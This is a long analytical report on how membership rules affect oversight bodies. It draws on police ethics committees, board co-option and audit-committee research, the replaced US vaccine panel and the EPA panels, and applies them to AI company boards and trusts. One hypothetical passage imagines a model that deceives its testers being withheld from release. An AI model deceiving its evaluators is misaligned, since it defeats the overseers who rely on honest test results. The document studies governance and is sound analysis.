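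Members sometimes got a franker answer, but not the one they wanted. One tool was designed to detect modern slavery, and members worried that immigration officials might use its results against the victims it identified. Dale said in 2019 that there was no intention of sharing the results. When a member pointed out that this was not a commitment, the team replied that it could not guarantee immigration officials would never use the information. The committee still supported the tool, with minor amendments.

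### Members who stayed

The committee had ten outside members in November 2019, and eight of them were still on its attendance lists in 2023. West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2022) records that one of the other two, Janine Green, had stepped down because of her work. Marion Oswald, a law professor, had chaired the committee since it began.

This continuity was useful when the force returned to the subject of serious violence in September 2023. According to West Midlands Police's *Serious Violence Precursors* (2023), the lab now wanted to identify the events that lead people into violence, to help the force meet a new legal duty to prevent it. The attendance list in West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee recommendations* (2023) includes six of the ten outside members who had rejected the earlier tool, and they probably remembered it.

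The official seats were less stable. A deputy chief constable had attended the first discussion of the violence tool, but by March 2024 Oswald was asking whether a senior police representative would come to future meetings, according to West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024). Tom McNeil, who had set up the committee while working in the commissioner's office, left that year.

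Outside members who joined in 2019 would normally have reached the six-year limit in 2025. The commissioner can extend their terms, and it is unclear how many remain.

### The study led by the committee's chair

*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) is the main academic study of the committee. In a six-month project, the researchers interviewed 26 people: ten from the committee, six from the police and the lab, and ten who represented community groups. They also reviewed the committee's papers and tried to examine six of the lab's projects. Only two of the six had dashboards in live use, and the researchers could not see one of those because it was confidential.

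The researchers concluded that such a committee can make police AI more valid and responsible, partly by helping officers understand the legal, scientific and ethical questions. The University of Northampton's *Northampton researchers help set the course for ethical use of artificial intelligence* adds that the committee had supported police operations without impeding them. But the researchers thought success depended on visible backing from the chief constable and commissioner, a capable secretariat and genuine representation of the community.

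They wrote that the committee has "no independent existence, budget or powers", and stressed that members need time to understand the technical and legal details. Workload had already been a problem in July 2020, when the committee asked the lab to concentrate on fewer projects and evaluate them properly before starting similar ones.

The study's independence is limited too. Oswald led it while chairing the committee, and the second-named author, Claire Paterson-Young, had been a member since at least 2019. Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible with an independent data ethics advisory* says that other researchers carried out the interviews and analysis. That reduces the problem, but ten interviewees were still discussing their own committee with their chair's research team, and the commissioner's office had helped to recruit participants. The study is a good guide to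 how the committee works and what it needs, but its favourable assessment of the committee deserves more caution.

### What has kept the committee going

Political support has probably mattered most. Both commissioners who held office during the committee's first five years backed it. After his re-election in 2024, Simon Foster wanted to make it a core function of his office, according to West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024). When a new chief constable arrived, McNeil met him to argue for the committee's work. McNeil could also point to praise from a House of Lords committee. That praise would have made the ethics committee more awkward to close.

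By 2024/25 the committee had become the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. That year it reviewed a chatbot for 101, the police non-emergency number. West Midlands PCC's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* says that, after members raised concerns, the force made the chatbot tell callers it was not a person and redesigned it so that they could reach a human.

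The panel also considered an algorithm to estimate whether people involved in stalking cases would go on to commit or suffer serious harm. Members worried that it would produce too many false positives and false negatives, and asked the force to bring it back after more work. The committee treated the violence tool in much the same way in 2019, so its mandate in practice seems to have stayed the same. However, the annual report was written for the commissioner's own governance board, so it may overstate the panel's influence.

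### If the commissioner's office disappears

The panel was active in 2024/25 and there is no public sign that it has closed, but it is unclear whether it was still meeting in late 2026. The government plans to abolish police and crime commissioners. The commissioner appoints the panel's chair and most of its members, supplies its secretariat and receives its advice, and the 2019 rules do not provide for a successor. If nobody took over these tasks, the panel could lapse as its members' terms ended, even if no one was dismissed.

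A mayor might well take them over. That happened in West Yorkshire, where a police ethics committee had existed since 2016. According to West Yorkshire Combined Authority's *Joint Independent Ethics Committee*, the mayor and chief constable separated the ethics committee from the audit committee in January 2022 and ordered a review of its membership. They wanted more suitable expertise and better representation of the community. A mayor in the West Midlands could improve the committee there in the same way, or let the terms of its most persistently critical members run out.

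The panel could also lose much of its work even if its membership stayed the same. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), the government wants a new National Police Service to buy technology centrally. A local panel might then see a tool only after the national service had chosen it, if at all. There is still local interest in such panels, however. *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI* (Elworthy, 2026) reported that independent experts would examine the Cambridgeshire force's use of the technology.

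### Comparison with a company's board

A company's board can dismiss the chief executive, but the committee could not have stopped the violence tool if the chief constable had insisted on it. Axon's ethics board is a closer comparison because it also only gave advice. Even this comparison makes the police committee look somewhat more influential than it was, because a police force has less to lose by following advice. West Midlands Police had no shareholders and no rival about to release a violence tool first, whereas a company that took the same advice might lose sales.

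The committee is more useful as evidence of how members reach their advice. Outsiders can read the questions its members asked and the answers they received. By comparison, outsiders know that OpenAI's safety committee delayed some models, but not what its members asked beforehand. The West Midlands minutes rarely name the member who asked a question, however, and every vote on the violence tool was unanimous. Readers can see that somebody asked whether 54 in 100 was good enough, but they cannot tell which member would have had to leave for nobody to ask it.

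## What research has measured about who sits on boards and expert panels

The West Midlands minutes record what one committee asked, but they don't show what different members would have asked. To estimate the effect of membership, researchers have to compare many bodies, or study one body before and after a large change. This is difficult with AI oversight bodies because there are few of them, most began after 2017, and hardly any publish their votes.

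Studying rare events, such as the dismissal of a chief executive, takes a lot of data. Large American companies force out about 2.5% of their chief executives a year, so a researcher watching one company would wait 40 years on average to see a dismissal. OpenAI's board has dismissed its chief executive once. A researcher who follows 1,500 companies for 15 years can study hundreds of cases. There are fewer government expert panels than companies, but some vote in public, and politicians have occasionally replaced all the members of a panel at once.

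### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) introduced the share of co-opted directors, those who joined after the chief executive took office, as a measure of the chief executive's influence over a board. Shareholders almost always elect the candidates a company puts forward, and the chief executive usually has some say in choosing them.

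Suppose a company has nine directors, seven of them independent of management. In the chief executive's first year, the only director who has joined since she took over is the finance chief, who is not independent. Over the next six years, four independent directors retire and four new independent directors replace them.

| | First year | Six years later |
|---|---|---|
| Directors who joined after the chief executive | 1 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
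| Co-opted share | 11% | 56% |
| Independent directors | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Independent directors who were there before her | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Newcomers may have less influence than longer-serving directors, so Coles and colleagues also calculated the share weighted by years of service. If the five newcomers have served a total of 12 years and the other four directors a total of 48, the weighted share is 12 out of 60, or 20%.

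The real companies came from the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and smaller American listed companies, and provided about 18,000 yearly observations between 1996 and 2010. On average, 47% of directors had joined after the chief executive, or 31% with the weighting.

#### Dismissal, pay and investment

Boards are more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company's shares have done badly. Coles and colleagues tested whether this link weakened as the proportion of co-opted directors rose. They compared each company with itself in other years and controlled for its size, the chief executive's time in office and other features of the board.

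The link weakened by almost two-thirds when the co-opted share of the board rose from its average of 47% to 79%, or about three more seats on a board of nine. It nearly disappeared when every director was co-opted. The measure of dismissal was rough. Because companies often describe a sacking as a resignation, the researchers counted any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out, which would include those who left for better jobs.

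When a company's stock had only matched the market, early departures of chief executives were more common on boards with a high proportion of co-opted directors. One possible reason is that a new chief executive has had little time to appoint directors or to fail. The finding is therefore about how boards respond to bad results, which is closer to the purpose of an oversight body than the overall number of dismissals.

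The same increase in the co-opted share also went with about 7% more pay for the chief executive, or roughly $345,000 a year. The extra pay did not seem to compensate for a riskier contract, because pay was no more closely tied to the share price than before.

The result for investment was weaker. Spending on buildings and equipment was about 3% above its average level, but the relationship disappeared when the researchers compared companies within an industry instead of each company with its own past. They also could not tell whether the extra spending was wasteful.

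#### A test that did not depend on the companies' own choices

All of these results could have another cause. For example, a successful chief executive might win both higher pay and more influence over appointments. To address this, Coles and colleagues used a rule change. In 2002 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq moved to require a majority of independent directors on every listed company's board, with the aim of making boards more independent of management. Companies that fell short generally added new directors, who counted as co-opted because the chief executive was already in office, so the reform raised the co-opted share.

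The researchers compared these companies with those that already complied, to remove the effects of other reforms made at the time. Pay still rose with the co-opted share, and dismissal still became less sensitive to poor returns, although the evidence for the latter was borderline. The results for investment and for how closely pay followed the share price could have been due to chance.

The new estimate of co-option's effect on pay was almost four times the original one. Taken literally, it implies that a fully co-opted board pays its chief executive more than twice as much as a board with no co-opted directors, which is hard to believe. The test is better evidence that co-option raises pay than it is of the size of the increase.

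### Why independence on paper missed the effect

Researchers had spent years looking for benefits from independent directors, with mixed results. An independent director is usually defined as someone who does not work for the company and has no close business or family ties to it. In the invented company, seven of the nine directors meet that test in both years, so a researcher who counted only independence would report no change.

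On the real boards, too, about 69% of directors were independent however long the chief executive had been in office, but the share who were co-opted, meaning they had joined under that chief executive, rose steadily with the chief executive's tenure. Roughly half of the independent directors in the sample were co-opted.

Coles and colleagues separated independent directors by whether they joined the board before or after the chief executive took office. Boards with more independent directors who joined before tended to pay the chief executive less and respond more strongly to bad returns, while the reverse was true of boards with more who joined after. These associations mostly cancel out when all independent directors are counted together.

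The directors who joined before the chief executive seem to have been the tougher supervisors. This is a little surprising, because they had usually hired the chief executive, and people tend to defend their own choices.

Newcomers might also be lenient with a chief executive because they don't yet know the company well enough to object. Coles and colleagues tested this by controlling for directors' average length of service, and the effect of co-option remained. Average service had no separate effect on dismissal or investment, and longer service was associated with lower pay for the chief executive. This is mild evidence against the idea that long-serving members inevitably become lenient. But nobody measured loyalty directly, and a newcomer may support a chief executive because the two agree about strategy.

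#### Is a protected chief executive always bad?

According to *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field, some later researchers think co-opted boards fail to protect shareholders, while others think they encourage managers to innovate. *The bright side of co‐opted boards*, which takes the second view, links these boards to more innovation. It suggests that managers will attempt risky research if they are unlikely to lose their jobs when it fails. The effect came mainly from co-opted independent directors, whose leniency worried Coles and colleagues.

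Miah (2025) is more critical of co-opted boards, finding that they tended to have more takeover defences, which further shield managers from outside discipline. Such boards were also associated with higher pay for managers and poor financial performance. These associations were weaker in companies that were otherwise well governed or had more women in senior positions.

Both views could be right about different companies. A drug developer may need directors who will wait ten years for results, while a badly run shop chain may need a new chief executive within months. We can't tell from an average over thousands of companies which situation a particular board is in.

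### Audit committees, where the law has specified the members

The audit committee is the part of a company's board that most resembles an AI oversight body, because it needs technical knowledge to check work that managers would prefer to present favorably. Its members monitor how the company prepares its accounts, examine management's difficult estimates and deal with the outside auditor.

Since 1999 the main American stock exchanges have required audit committees to have at least three members, all independent. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, put the independence requirement into law and made the committee, instead of management, responsible for appointing the auditor. Since 2003 companies have also had to disclose whether the committee includes a financial expert and, if it doesn't, explain why, though they don't have to appoint one.

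#### Independence

In *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes on Audit Committee*, Kim and Klein (2017) asked whether the 1999 rule had any benefit. Some earlier studies that compared companies had found less fraud, or fewer corrections to past accounts, where the whole committee was independent, while others had found no difference. Such comparisons can mislead because a careful company may choose both an independent committee and honest accounts, without one causing the other.

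The rule forced some companies to change while others already complied. Kim and Klein followed the share prices of 1,122 companies around the announcements that led up to it. Shares in the companies that had to change didn't rise compared with the rest, which suggests that investors didn't expect better oversight. Even companies with a record of unreliable accounts, which had the most to gain, saw no benefit.

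Share prices reflect only what investors believe, so Kim and Klein also compared the quality of the accounts before and after the rule took effect. They found no improvement attributable to the rule.

About 2% of the companies, including Apple and Costco, used an exemption to keep a member who was not independent, saying they needed the person's experience. A uniform rule can exclude someone useful, and gains at some companies may have cancelled out losses at others. The study is therefore evidence against expecting much from an independence requirement alone, but it does not show that independence never matters.

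Independent committees may still behave differently in ways that investors don't notice. In a review of older research, Ghafran found that larger, more independent and more expert committees tended to ask for more extensive outside audits. Auditors also tended to do less consultancy work for companies with more independent committees, which gives them less reason to please management.

#### Expertise, and who gets to choose the expert

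The evidence in favour of accounting experts is more consistent. In *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts*, Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues (2023) cite several studies that link these experts to better financial reporting, then ask why some companies don't appoint any.

One study covered 21,039 yearly observations of American companies from 2006 to 2017. The researchers scored each chief executive's power using job titles, shareholdings, experience, prestige and social ties to the directors who nominate new members. A company at the 75th percentile of power was 23% less likely to appoint an accounting expert to the audit committee than one at the 25th. The average company had a 13% chance of making such an appointment in a given year, so the difference is only about three percentage points.

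Companies with powerful chief executives were also less likely to have the most effective kind of expert, which the researchers defined as someone experienced, of high standing and without social ties to the chief executive. When their experts were weaker, these companies seemed to rely more on accounting judgements to reach the profits analysts had forecast.

Bedford and colleagues found no evidence that accounting experts leave companies with domineering bosses more often, or demand more money to join them, as would be expected if good accountants avoided such bosses. They found that the chief executive's social ties to the nominating directors mattered, which points to informal influence. Chief executives are not allowed to sit on the nominating committee at most listed companies, but in one set of interviews that Bedford and colleagues cite, 73% of directors said the chief executive influenced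 the choice of audit committee members.

*The Monitoring Effectiveness of Co-opted Audit Committees* (Cassell, Myers and colleagues, 2018) applied the co-option measure to audit committees. The larger the share of members who had joined the board after the chief executive took office, the more often the company misstated its accounts, and the more it relied on accounting adjustments that depend on management's judgement. For much of the period since 2002, the law required all of these committees to be independent, so committees that meet the legal definition can still differ in ways that affect the accounts.

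*Board co-option and audit quality*, based on 9,605 yearly observations, links co-opted boards to weaker auditing. It measures audit quality indirectly, by whether the company hired one of the four largest accounting firms and how much it paid. A high fee may reflect a thorough audit, but an auditor may also charge more because the accounts are disorganized.

### Staggered boards

On a staggered board of nine, a hostile buyer who wins every vote usually gets three seats at the first annual meeting and has to wait another year for a majority. Anthropic plans to adopt such a board once its founders' controlling share is gone.

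The law professor Lucian Bebchuk and his co-authors argue that staggered boards protect bad managers. In a 2002 study of hostile bids, Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian found that a target with an effective staggered board had a 61% chance of staying independent, compared with 34% for other targets. Shareholders did not seem to gain from the resistance, because they missed the price the bidder had offered. Bebchuk and Cohen later reported that companies with staggered boards were worth less than similar companies without them. Coles and colleagues cite a 2007 study that found chief executives' pay depended less on results at companies with staggered boards.

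Martijn Cremers and his co-authors, Litov and Sepe, questioned whether staggered boards lower a company's value or whether companies with low values adopt them. A company whose share price is already low has more reason to fear a takeover, and so to adopt a staggered board. When they followed companies over more than three decades, they found that adopting one did not generally reduce a company's value. Value tended to rise at companies that did a lot of research or depended on long relationships with customers and suppliers. Their explanation is that a staggered board makes a company's long-term commitments more credible. An engineer will spend years on a project, and a supplier will build a specialised factory, only if they trust that a new owner won't soon cancel the work.

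Researchers disagree mostly about how staggered board terms affect a company's value, because the answer depends on which companies and years they compare. There is much less doubt that staggered terms delay a change of control. A founder who wants an oversight body to outlast a hostile appointing authority can rely on that delay, but it will protect a negligent body for just as long. The delay works only if nobody can dismiss members early, since a president or company with that power doesn't need to wait for their terms to end.

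### The vaccine panel replaced in 2025

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longstanding critic of vaccines, removed all 17 members and chose replacements. This is an unusually visible case of complete turnover because the panel votes in public.

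The new panel voted very differently from the old one. In June 2024 the old panel voted 11 to 0 to recommend that season's COVID-19 vaccine for everyone aged six months or older. In September 2025 the new panel voted 12 to 0 to leave the decision to individuals. For decades the panel had advised vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B, but in December 2025 the new members voted 8 to 3 to end the general recommendation for babies whose mothers had tested negative.

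The hepatitis B vote is better evidence than the COVID-19 vote that membership mattered. COVID-19 had become less dangerous to most people, and the old panel had already been considering narrower advice in the spring of 2025. Hepatitis B had not changed in a comparable way, and it is hard to imagine the previous members casting the same vote. Choosing every member still did not give Kennedy control of every vote, since three of his appointees voted against.

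#### What the panel's votes were worth

National vaccine policy would probably have changed somewhat even if all 17 panel members had kept their seats, because a new secretary affects more than the panel's membership. Kennedy withdrew the COVID-19 recommendation for healthy children and pregnant women in May 2025, before he dismissed anyone. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children, and the panel did not vote on the change.

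The old members could still have made this more awkward for him by voting the other way in public. So how the replacement changed the panel's advice is clearer than how much it changed vaccination policy.

#### The courts

Medical groups led by the American Academy of Pediatrics sued under the law that governs how federal agencies make decisions (Techdirt, *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS*, 2026). On 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy ruled largely in their favour. He found that Kennedy had picked "distinctly unqualified" people, although a separate statute, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, requires such panels to be balanced. Murphy blocked 13 appointees from serving, set aside the new panel's votes and halted the January cuts (Raymond, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, 2026).

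Unlike the dispute over Trump's dismissals from the privacy board, this part of the ruling concerned the people Kennedy appointed. Rules on qualifications and balance can therefore limit whom an official appoints, even when the official has every right to dismiss the old members. How well these rules work depends on how willing judges are to decide who is an expert.

The government appealed only the block on the 13 appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, its lawyer said the panel could not meet because a court might block any new members too. The panel had cancelled two meetings since March and lacked a quorum to make recommendations on flu vaccines. Chief Judge David Barron said Murphy's order did not explain why blocking the appointees was justified, and one judge could not tell what authority the order rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine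 Advisers*.

Each side blamed the other for the delay. In June, the medical groups accused the health department of stalling the appeal for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*. The ruling undid the votes the doctors objected to but could not restore the former panel, and the country had no working panel for more than six months.

### The environment agency's scientists and their grants

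In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists who held the agency's research grants from serving on its advisory committees. He argued that people who depended on the agency for money could not advise it independently. University researchers had to give up either their grants or their committee seats. The rule exempted employees of state, local and tribal governments, and it did not exclude scientists who worked for companies the agency regulated.

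A grant from an agency can give a scientist a reason to agree with that agency. But grants go to people who are good at the subject, so the rule was likely to remove expertise along with the conflict of interest. Federal courts ruled against it in 2020, mainly because the agency had not properly explained why it no longer considered grants and committee service compatible.

The most informative episode involved a different change of membership, the EPA's 2018 decision to disband a panel of specialists. The panel had been helping the agency's clean air committee, which advises on limits for pollutants such as fine soot. The specialists met without official standing in October 2019 and recommended lowering the annual limit for soot from 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air to between 8 and 10. The official committee was reviewing the same limit at about the same time. Its members disagreed,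 and some supported keeping the limit at 12, which the agency did.

The two groups considered much the same evidence under the same administration, so a change of president cannot explain why their advice differed. The comparison is still not a clean experiment, because the previous administration had picked most of the specialists, and people who travel to an unofficial meeting to continue cancelled work probably feel strongly about it. The specialists may also have known more about the effects of soot.

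In 2021 the Biden administration dismissed the members of the agency's main science committees and appointed new ones. All the members of the new clean air committee thought 12 was too high, and in 2024 the agency lowered the limit to 9. By then there was more research and a president who favoured stricter rules, so this second change is harder to interpret. The Trump administration dismissed the committees' members again in January 2025.

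### Applying the results to AI bodies

The label "independent" in an AI company's charter or press release is a poor guide to how a director will behave. Even without seeing confidential minutes, outsiders can find out which directors joined after the chief executive and who chose them. In September 2026, 82% of OpenAI's directors were co-opted, meaning they had joined after the chief executive, compared with an average of 47% in the S&P 1500.

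Coles and colleagues count directors as co-opted if they joined the board after the chief executive took office. They used arrival dates because they could not see who had chosen each director in thousands of companies. The measure works best where the chief executive influences appointments, which some AI companies have tried to prevent. Anthropic's chief executive has held the post since the company began, so every outside director counts as co-opted, including the three that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected. In a single company, researchers can often ask who chose each director, which is more informative than the arrival date.

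In research on audit committees, directors reported that chief executives influenced nominations even where the rules kept the chief executive off the nominating committee. An AI company could comply with a similar ban and still fill its safety committee with the chief executive's friends. It could also satisfy a rule that requires only independence by appointing impressive people who cannot judge a safety test, much as companies with powerful chief executives seem to appoint audit committee members who cannot judge accounting.

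The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI oversight. A figure such as 7% more pay describes American listed companies before 2011, and there is no reason to expect the same number for, say, the delay of a dangerous model. Even the direction is uncertain, because in these studies a good board serves shareholders, for example by dismissing a chief executive whose company's shares have done badly. Suppose a chief executive holds back a profitable model for six months because it deceives its testers, and the shares fall. A tough board might dismiss her, while a loyal, co-opted one might let her continue. The same loyalty would be dangerous if the chief executive wanted to release the model early.

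The vaccine and environmental panels are closest to government AI boards, whose members an incoming minister or president may replace together. They show that replacing members this way can reverse a body's advice within months. They are poor evidence of what happens when only one or two members leave, which is more common at companies. The effect then depends on the remaining members' views, as it did on the invented committee that reviewed medical software.

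Researchers who want to repeat the audit studies on AI bodies will lack a consistent record of failures. When a company has misstated its profits, it often has to publish a correction, which gives researchers a dated record of what the audit committee missed. A safety committee that wrongly approves a model may leave no such record, because the harm may be spread among millions of users or the company may fix the fault quietly. Until AI companies have to report such failures in a standard form, along with who sat on the committee at the time, nobody will be able to calculate how often co-opted members wrongly approve a model.

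## What the cases share and which membership rules held

There are too few recorded failures of AI oversight bodies to analyze statistically, so the best evidence about their membership rules comes from comparing the seven cases. In this table, the American privacy board represents the government boards.

| Body | Who appoints | Who can remove | Term | Power | Change in membership | Working mandate afterwards |
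|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's advisory council | Google | Google, with no published procedure | 2019 only | Advice | One member withdrew, then Google cancelled the council | Work never began |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon at first; later members needed the board's approval | Unclear | Unclear | Advice | Nine members resigned together | A new council advised Axon and published less |
| OpenAI's foundation board and safety committee | Sitting directors | Sitting directors | No limit in the 2025 agreement | Replace company directors; delay or halt models | Most directors left after dismissing Altman | Grew to include model releases |
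| Anthropic's trust | Company's board at first, then the trustees | Trustees, by not renewing a term | One year, renewable | Elect four of seven directors | Four of five founding trustees left | Elects more directors, without an alignment specialist |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Members, with trustees' approval | Trustees, normally after a two-thirds vote of members | Three years, up to nine in total | Binding on posts, advice on policy | Five of 20 founding members left | More work on AI, reportedly fewer referrals |
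| US privacy board | President, with the Senate's consent | President, though the courts are still deciding | Six years | Investigation and advice | Trump dismissed three of four members | One member approves staff reports |
| West Midlands Police committee | Commissioner, with the chief constable's agreement | Both officials together, with written reasons | Three years, normally two terms at most | Published advice | Eight of ten outside members stayed from 2019 to 2023 | Changed little |

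At Google, Axon and OpenAI, most or all of the members left within days of a dispute, and the privacy board lost most of its members within days of a change of president. Such sudden losses are dangerous largely because the people under oversight can then have a large say in how the body is rebuilt. Axon designed its new council itself, and Altman's side negotiated over the directors who would supervise him. The president, whose agencies the privacy board watches, decides whether to nominate enough people for a quorum.

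Meta's Oversight Board is the clearest exception. It kept three-quarters of its founding members, but its work changed because Meta rewrote its policies and reportedly sent the board fewer cases. Anthropic's trust lost nearly all its founding trustees without a public dispute, and gained the right to elect more directors over the same period. The West Midlands was the only case in which both the membership and the work stayed steady.

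These seven cases can't show how often membership matters. People know about them because something visible happened, and a body whose members became lenient in private would probably not be on the list. In disputes, it is also hard to tell whether a change of membership weakened the body or resulted from its weakness. Axon bypassed its board before anyone resigned, so the board had already lost influence when members left.

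### Design options from 2023

Researchers had proposed many of the relevant rules before most of these events. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, set out a company's options under five questions: what the board should do, what legal form it should take, who should sit on it, how it should decide and what resources it needs. At the time, Meta's Oversight Board was the only such body they knew of that could make binding decisions.

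A board might advise the company's directors, oversee model releases, help to assess risks, review how the company manages them, interpret its ethics principles or hear from whistleblowers. OpenAI's safety committee has since tried overseeing releases and has formally requested delays at least twice. It also became a contact point for complaints in 2026, when three dismissed safety researchers wrote to it. Schuett and colleagues had warned that hearing from whistleblowers works only if employees trust the board, and that giving a board this role could easily make things worse.

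An oversight body can be either a separate legal entity with a contract or a group inside the company. An internal group, such as the DeepMind committee that played a part in releasing the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, gets information more easily, but management can disband it at will. An external board can bind the company by contract, though the worst legal consequence of ignoring it is liability for breach of contract. It could also serve several companies and build up expertise, as Meta's board has long wanted to do.

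Schuett and colleagues thought a board would be more independent if it chose its own later members, because a company that appoints them can gradually change the board's direction. Self-selection can stop outsiders from packing a body, but it leaves nobody to step in when the members fail to fill a seat. Anthropic's trustees have not filled all their seats since December 2023, and OpenAI's directors reportedly could not agree on new colleagues that year.

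The contract could let the company's directors override the ethics board only with the same voting majority that the ethics board had reached, an option not tried in any of the seven cases. Directors would then have to be unanimous to overrule a unanimous ethics board.

The paper also suggested further research on letting an ethics board appoint some of the company's directors. Anthropic, which had been working on such an arrangement since 2021, announced its trust five months later.

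The paper's most important claim is that most of a board's value depends on whether its members are willing and able to do the job. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, similarly called the choice of Anthropic's five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Membership rules can't remove that gamble, but they can limit who chooses members and how often.

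### How fast a majority can change

A body can lose its original majority within a few years even if nobody is trying to change it. Suppose that each of five members has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. After three years, each member has a 51.2% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of still being there and a 48.8% chance of having left. The chances that exactly three, four or five members have left are 30.5%, 14.5% and 2.8%, so the chance that the original members no longer hold a majority is about 48%.

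| Years since the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least three of the original five have gone | 6% | 25% | 48% | 67% | 80% |

Making the body larger hardly helps. With seven seats, the chance that at least four original members have gone after three years is 47%.

The yearly rate of departure matters far more. Meta's Oversight Board lost founding members at an average of about 5% a year, and the West Midlands committee lost outside members at a similar rate until 2023. At 5% a year, a body of five has a 2% chance of losing its original majority within three years. Anthropic's trust lost founding trustees at about 40% a year, and at that rate the chance would be 93%. Four departures are too few to estimate the trust's rate precisely, but it was clearly much higher than the other two.

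Members often do not leave independently of one another. If each of 12 members independently had a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that nine or more would leave in the same year would be about 1 in 16,000. Nine of Axon's members left together in response to the same announcement. A low average rate of departure therefore does little to rule out a mass resignation.

Deliberate replacement follows a different timetable, which depends on how often seats fall vacant. On a seven-member board where one official makes every appointment and members always serve their full terms, a new official needs four vacancies to appoint a majority. If one seat falls vacant each year, the first vacancy comes within a year and the fourth three years later, so appointing a majority takes three to four years. If a seat falls vacant only every second year, it takes six to eight.

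On the slower timetable, gaining a majority takes longer than a four-year presidency, but this requires 14-year terms, and few experts would promise to serve that long. Early departures shorten the wait. If two members resign soon after the official takes office, the official needs only two scheduled vacancies for a majority, which occur within two years on the yearly timetable. An official who already agrees with three of the seven members needs just one vacancy.

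### Rules about who gets a seat

When several parties appoint members, they can either agree on every member or each fill a share of the seats. The West Midlands committee uses joint agreement, and its membership stayed steady while both officials supported it. Joint agreement keeps out anyone whom one side finds unacceptable, but seats stay empty if the parties deadlock. Separate shares avoid that deadlock but risk creating factions. Anthropic's board has separate shares, and the trust lost its majority there when one of the four seats it fills became vacant.

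The privacy board's limit on members from one party did not preserve its balance, because the law doesn't require the president to fill the other party's seats. A rule that only restricts appointments does little to constrain someone who prefers to leave seats empty.

Reserving seats for specific kinds of expertise worked better in the West Midlands, where the quorum must include a data scientist and a human rights expert. If officials had left those seats empty, the committee could not have given valid advice. Anthropic has a weaker rule, a list of fields its trustees are meant to cover, which has not kept an alignment specialist on the trust.

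The rule makes meetings harder to hold. An appointer can also satisfy it with a weak expert, as companies with powerful chief executives seem to do on audit committees. Publishing the qualifications for each seat and letting a professional body propose candidates would make that harder.

A cooling-off period bars members from working for the organisation they oversaw until some time after they leave. None of the company bodies is known to have one, and Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's trust to its management is the kind of move it would cover. The main drawback is that it would make recruitment harder. Schuett and colleagues note that the relevant expertise is scarce, and a person on a one-year term might not accept a further year's ban on working for one of the largest employers in the field. A rule less likely to deter recruits would require members to tell their colleagues when job talks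 begin and to stop voting from that day, but it would not stop a member from being agreeable in the hope of a future offer.

### Rules about leaving and replacement

Staggered terms failed to protect the privacy board because Trump removed members before their terms ended. Anthropic's plan to stagger its directors' terms after the founders' control ends has yet to take effect. According to KSL, large American companies have mostly switched this century from staggered terms to electing all directors every year, so that shareholders can respond faster to decisions about pay or strategy. If an oversight body were elected this way, all its cautious members could lose their seats after a single bad year for profits.

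Allowing removal only for cause directly limits early dismissal. Schuett and colleagues recommended that removal require both a special majority and a special reason, and that members not be removed over their decisions. Meta's rules contain these elements, although a separate clause lets the trustees act without a vote of the board. No member is publicly known to have lost a seat against their will. The U.S. Supreme Court has struck down for-cause protection for trade commissioners, and the privacy board's protection is still in dispute. An American company can therefore promise its overseers more job security than Congress can promise the members of a powerful regulator.

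The drawback is that lazy or mediocre members also keep their seats. Fixed terms eventually remove them, but automatic renewal, which Meta's board has, delays this for up to nine years.

A deadline for filling a vacancy has been met once, when OpenAI appointed Christiano within the year that the attorneys general had allowed. Anthropic's trust had no known deadline for replacing Kreps. His seat on the company's board was still empty more than five months later, and loops thought the trust should "really get on filling that vacant seat".

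Missing a deadline needs to have a consequence. For example, if the trustees left a board seat empty for 90 days, the directors they had already elected could fill it temporarily. That would restore the four-to-three majority of trustee-elected directors without letting management choose the fourth. Deadlines may lead to hurried choices, so the first appointment should be short.

### Rules that protect the work

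Meta's case shows that members who are secure in their seats still need money and something to do. Meta can't take back what it has paid into the Oversight Board's trust, but the board's future funding isn't guaranteed. Schuett and colleagues put the board's budget at $20 million a year. Meta would have had to give $500 million, earning 4% a year after inflation, to fund that indefinitely, and it would then have had no financial hold over a board that did its job badly. A fixed yearly fee from several companies would cost each of them less and be harder for any one of them to withdraw.

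Publishing advice has worked well in the West Midlands, where it let outsiders see the committee reject a tool the police wanted. Publication is easier to undo when the company controls the website, as at Axon, where the old board's reports disappeared, so members should have the right to publish independently. That right can conflict with confidentiality. A company may share less with people who can publish, and the Oversight Board withholds the names of the members who heard a case to protect their safety.

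Reasons for departure are easier to publish, but few bodies do it consistently. Former members of Axon's ethics board explained theirs in detail. The Oversight Board's roster lists none, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a member left for career reasons or over a disagreement. Publishing a short statement that the departing member writes and the organisation can't edit would fix most of this. Some would be as brief as the one Acquisti posted when he left Google's council.

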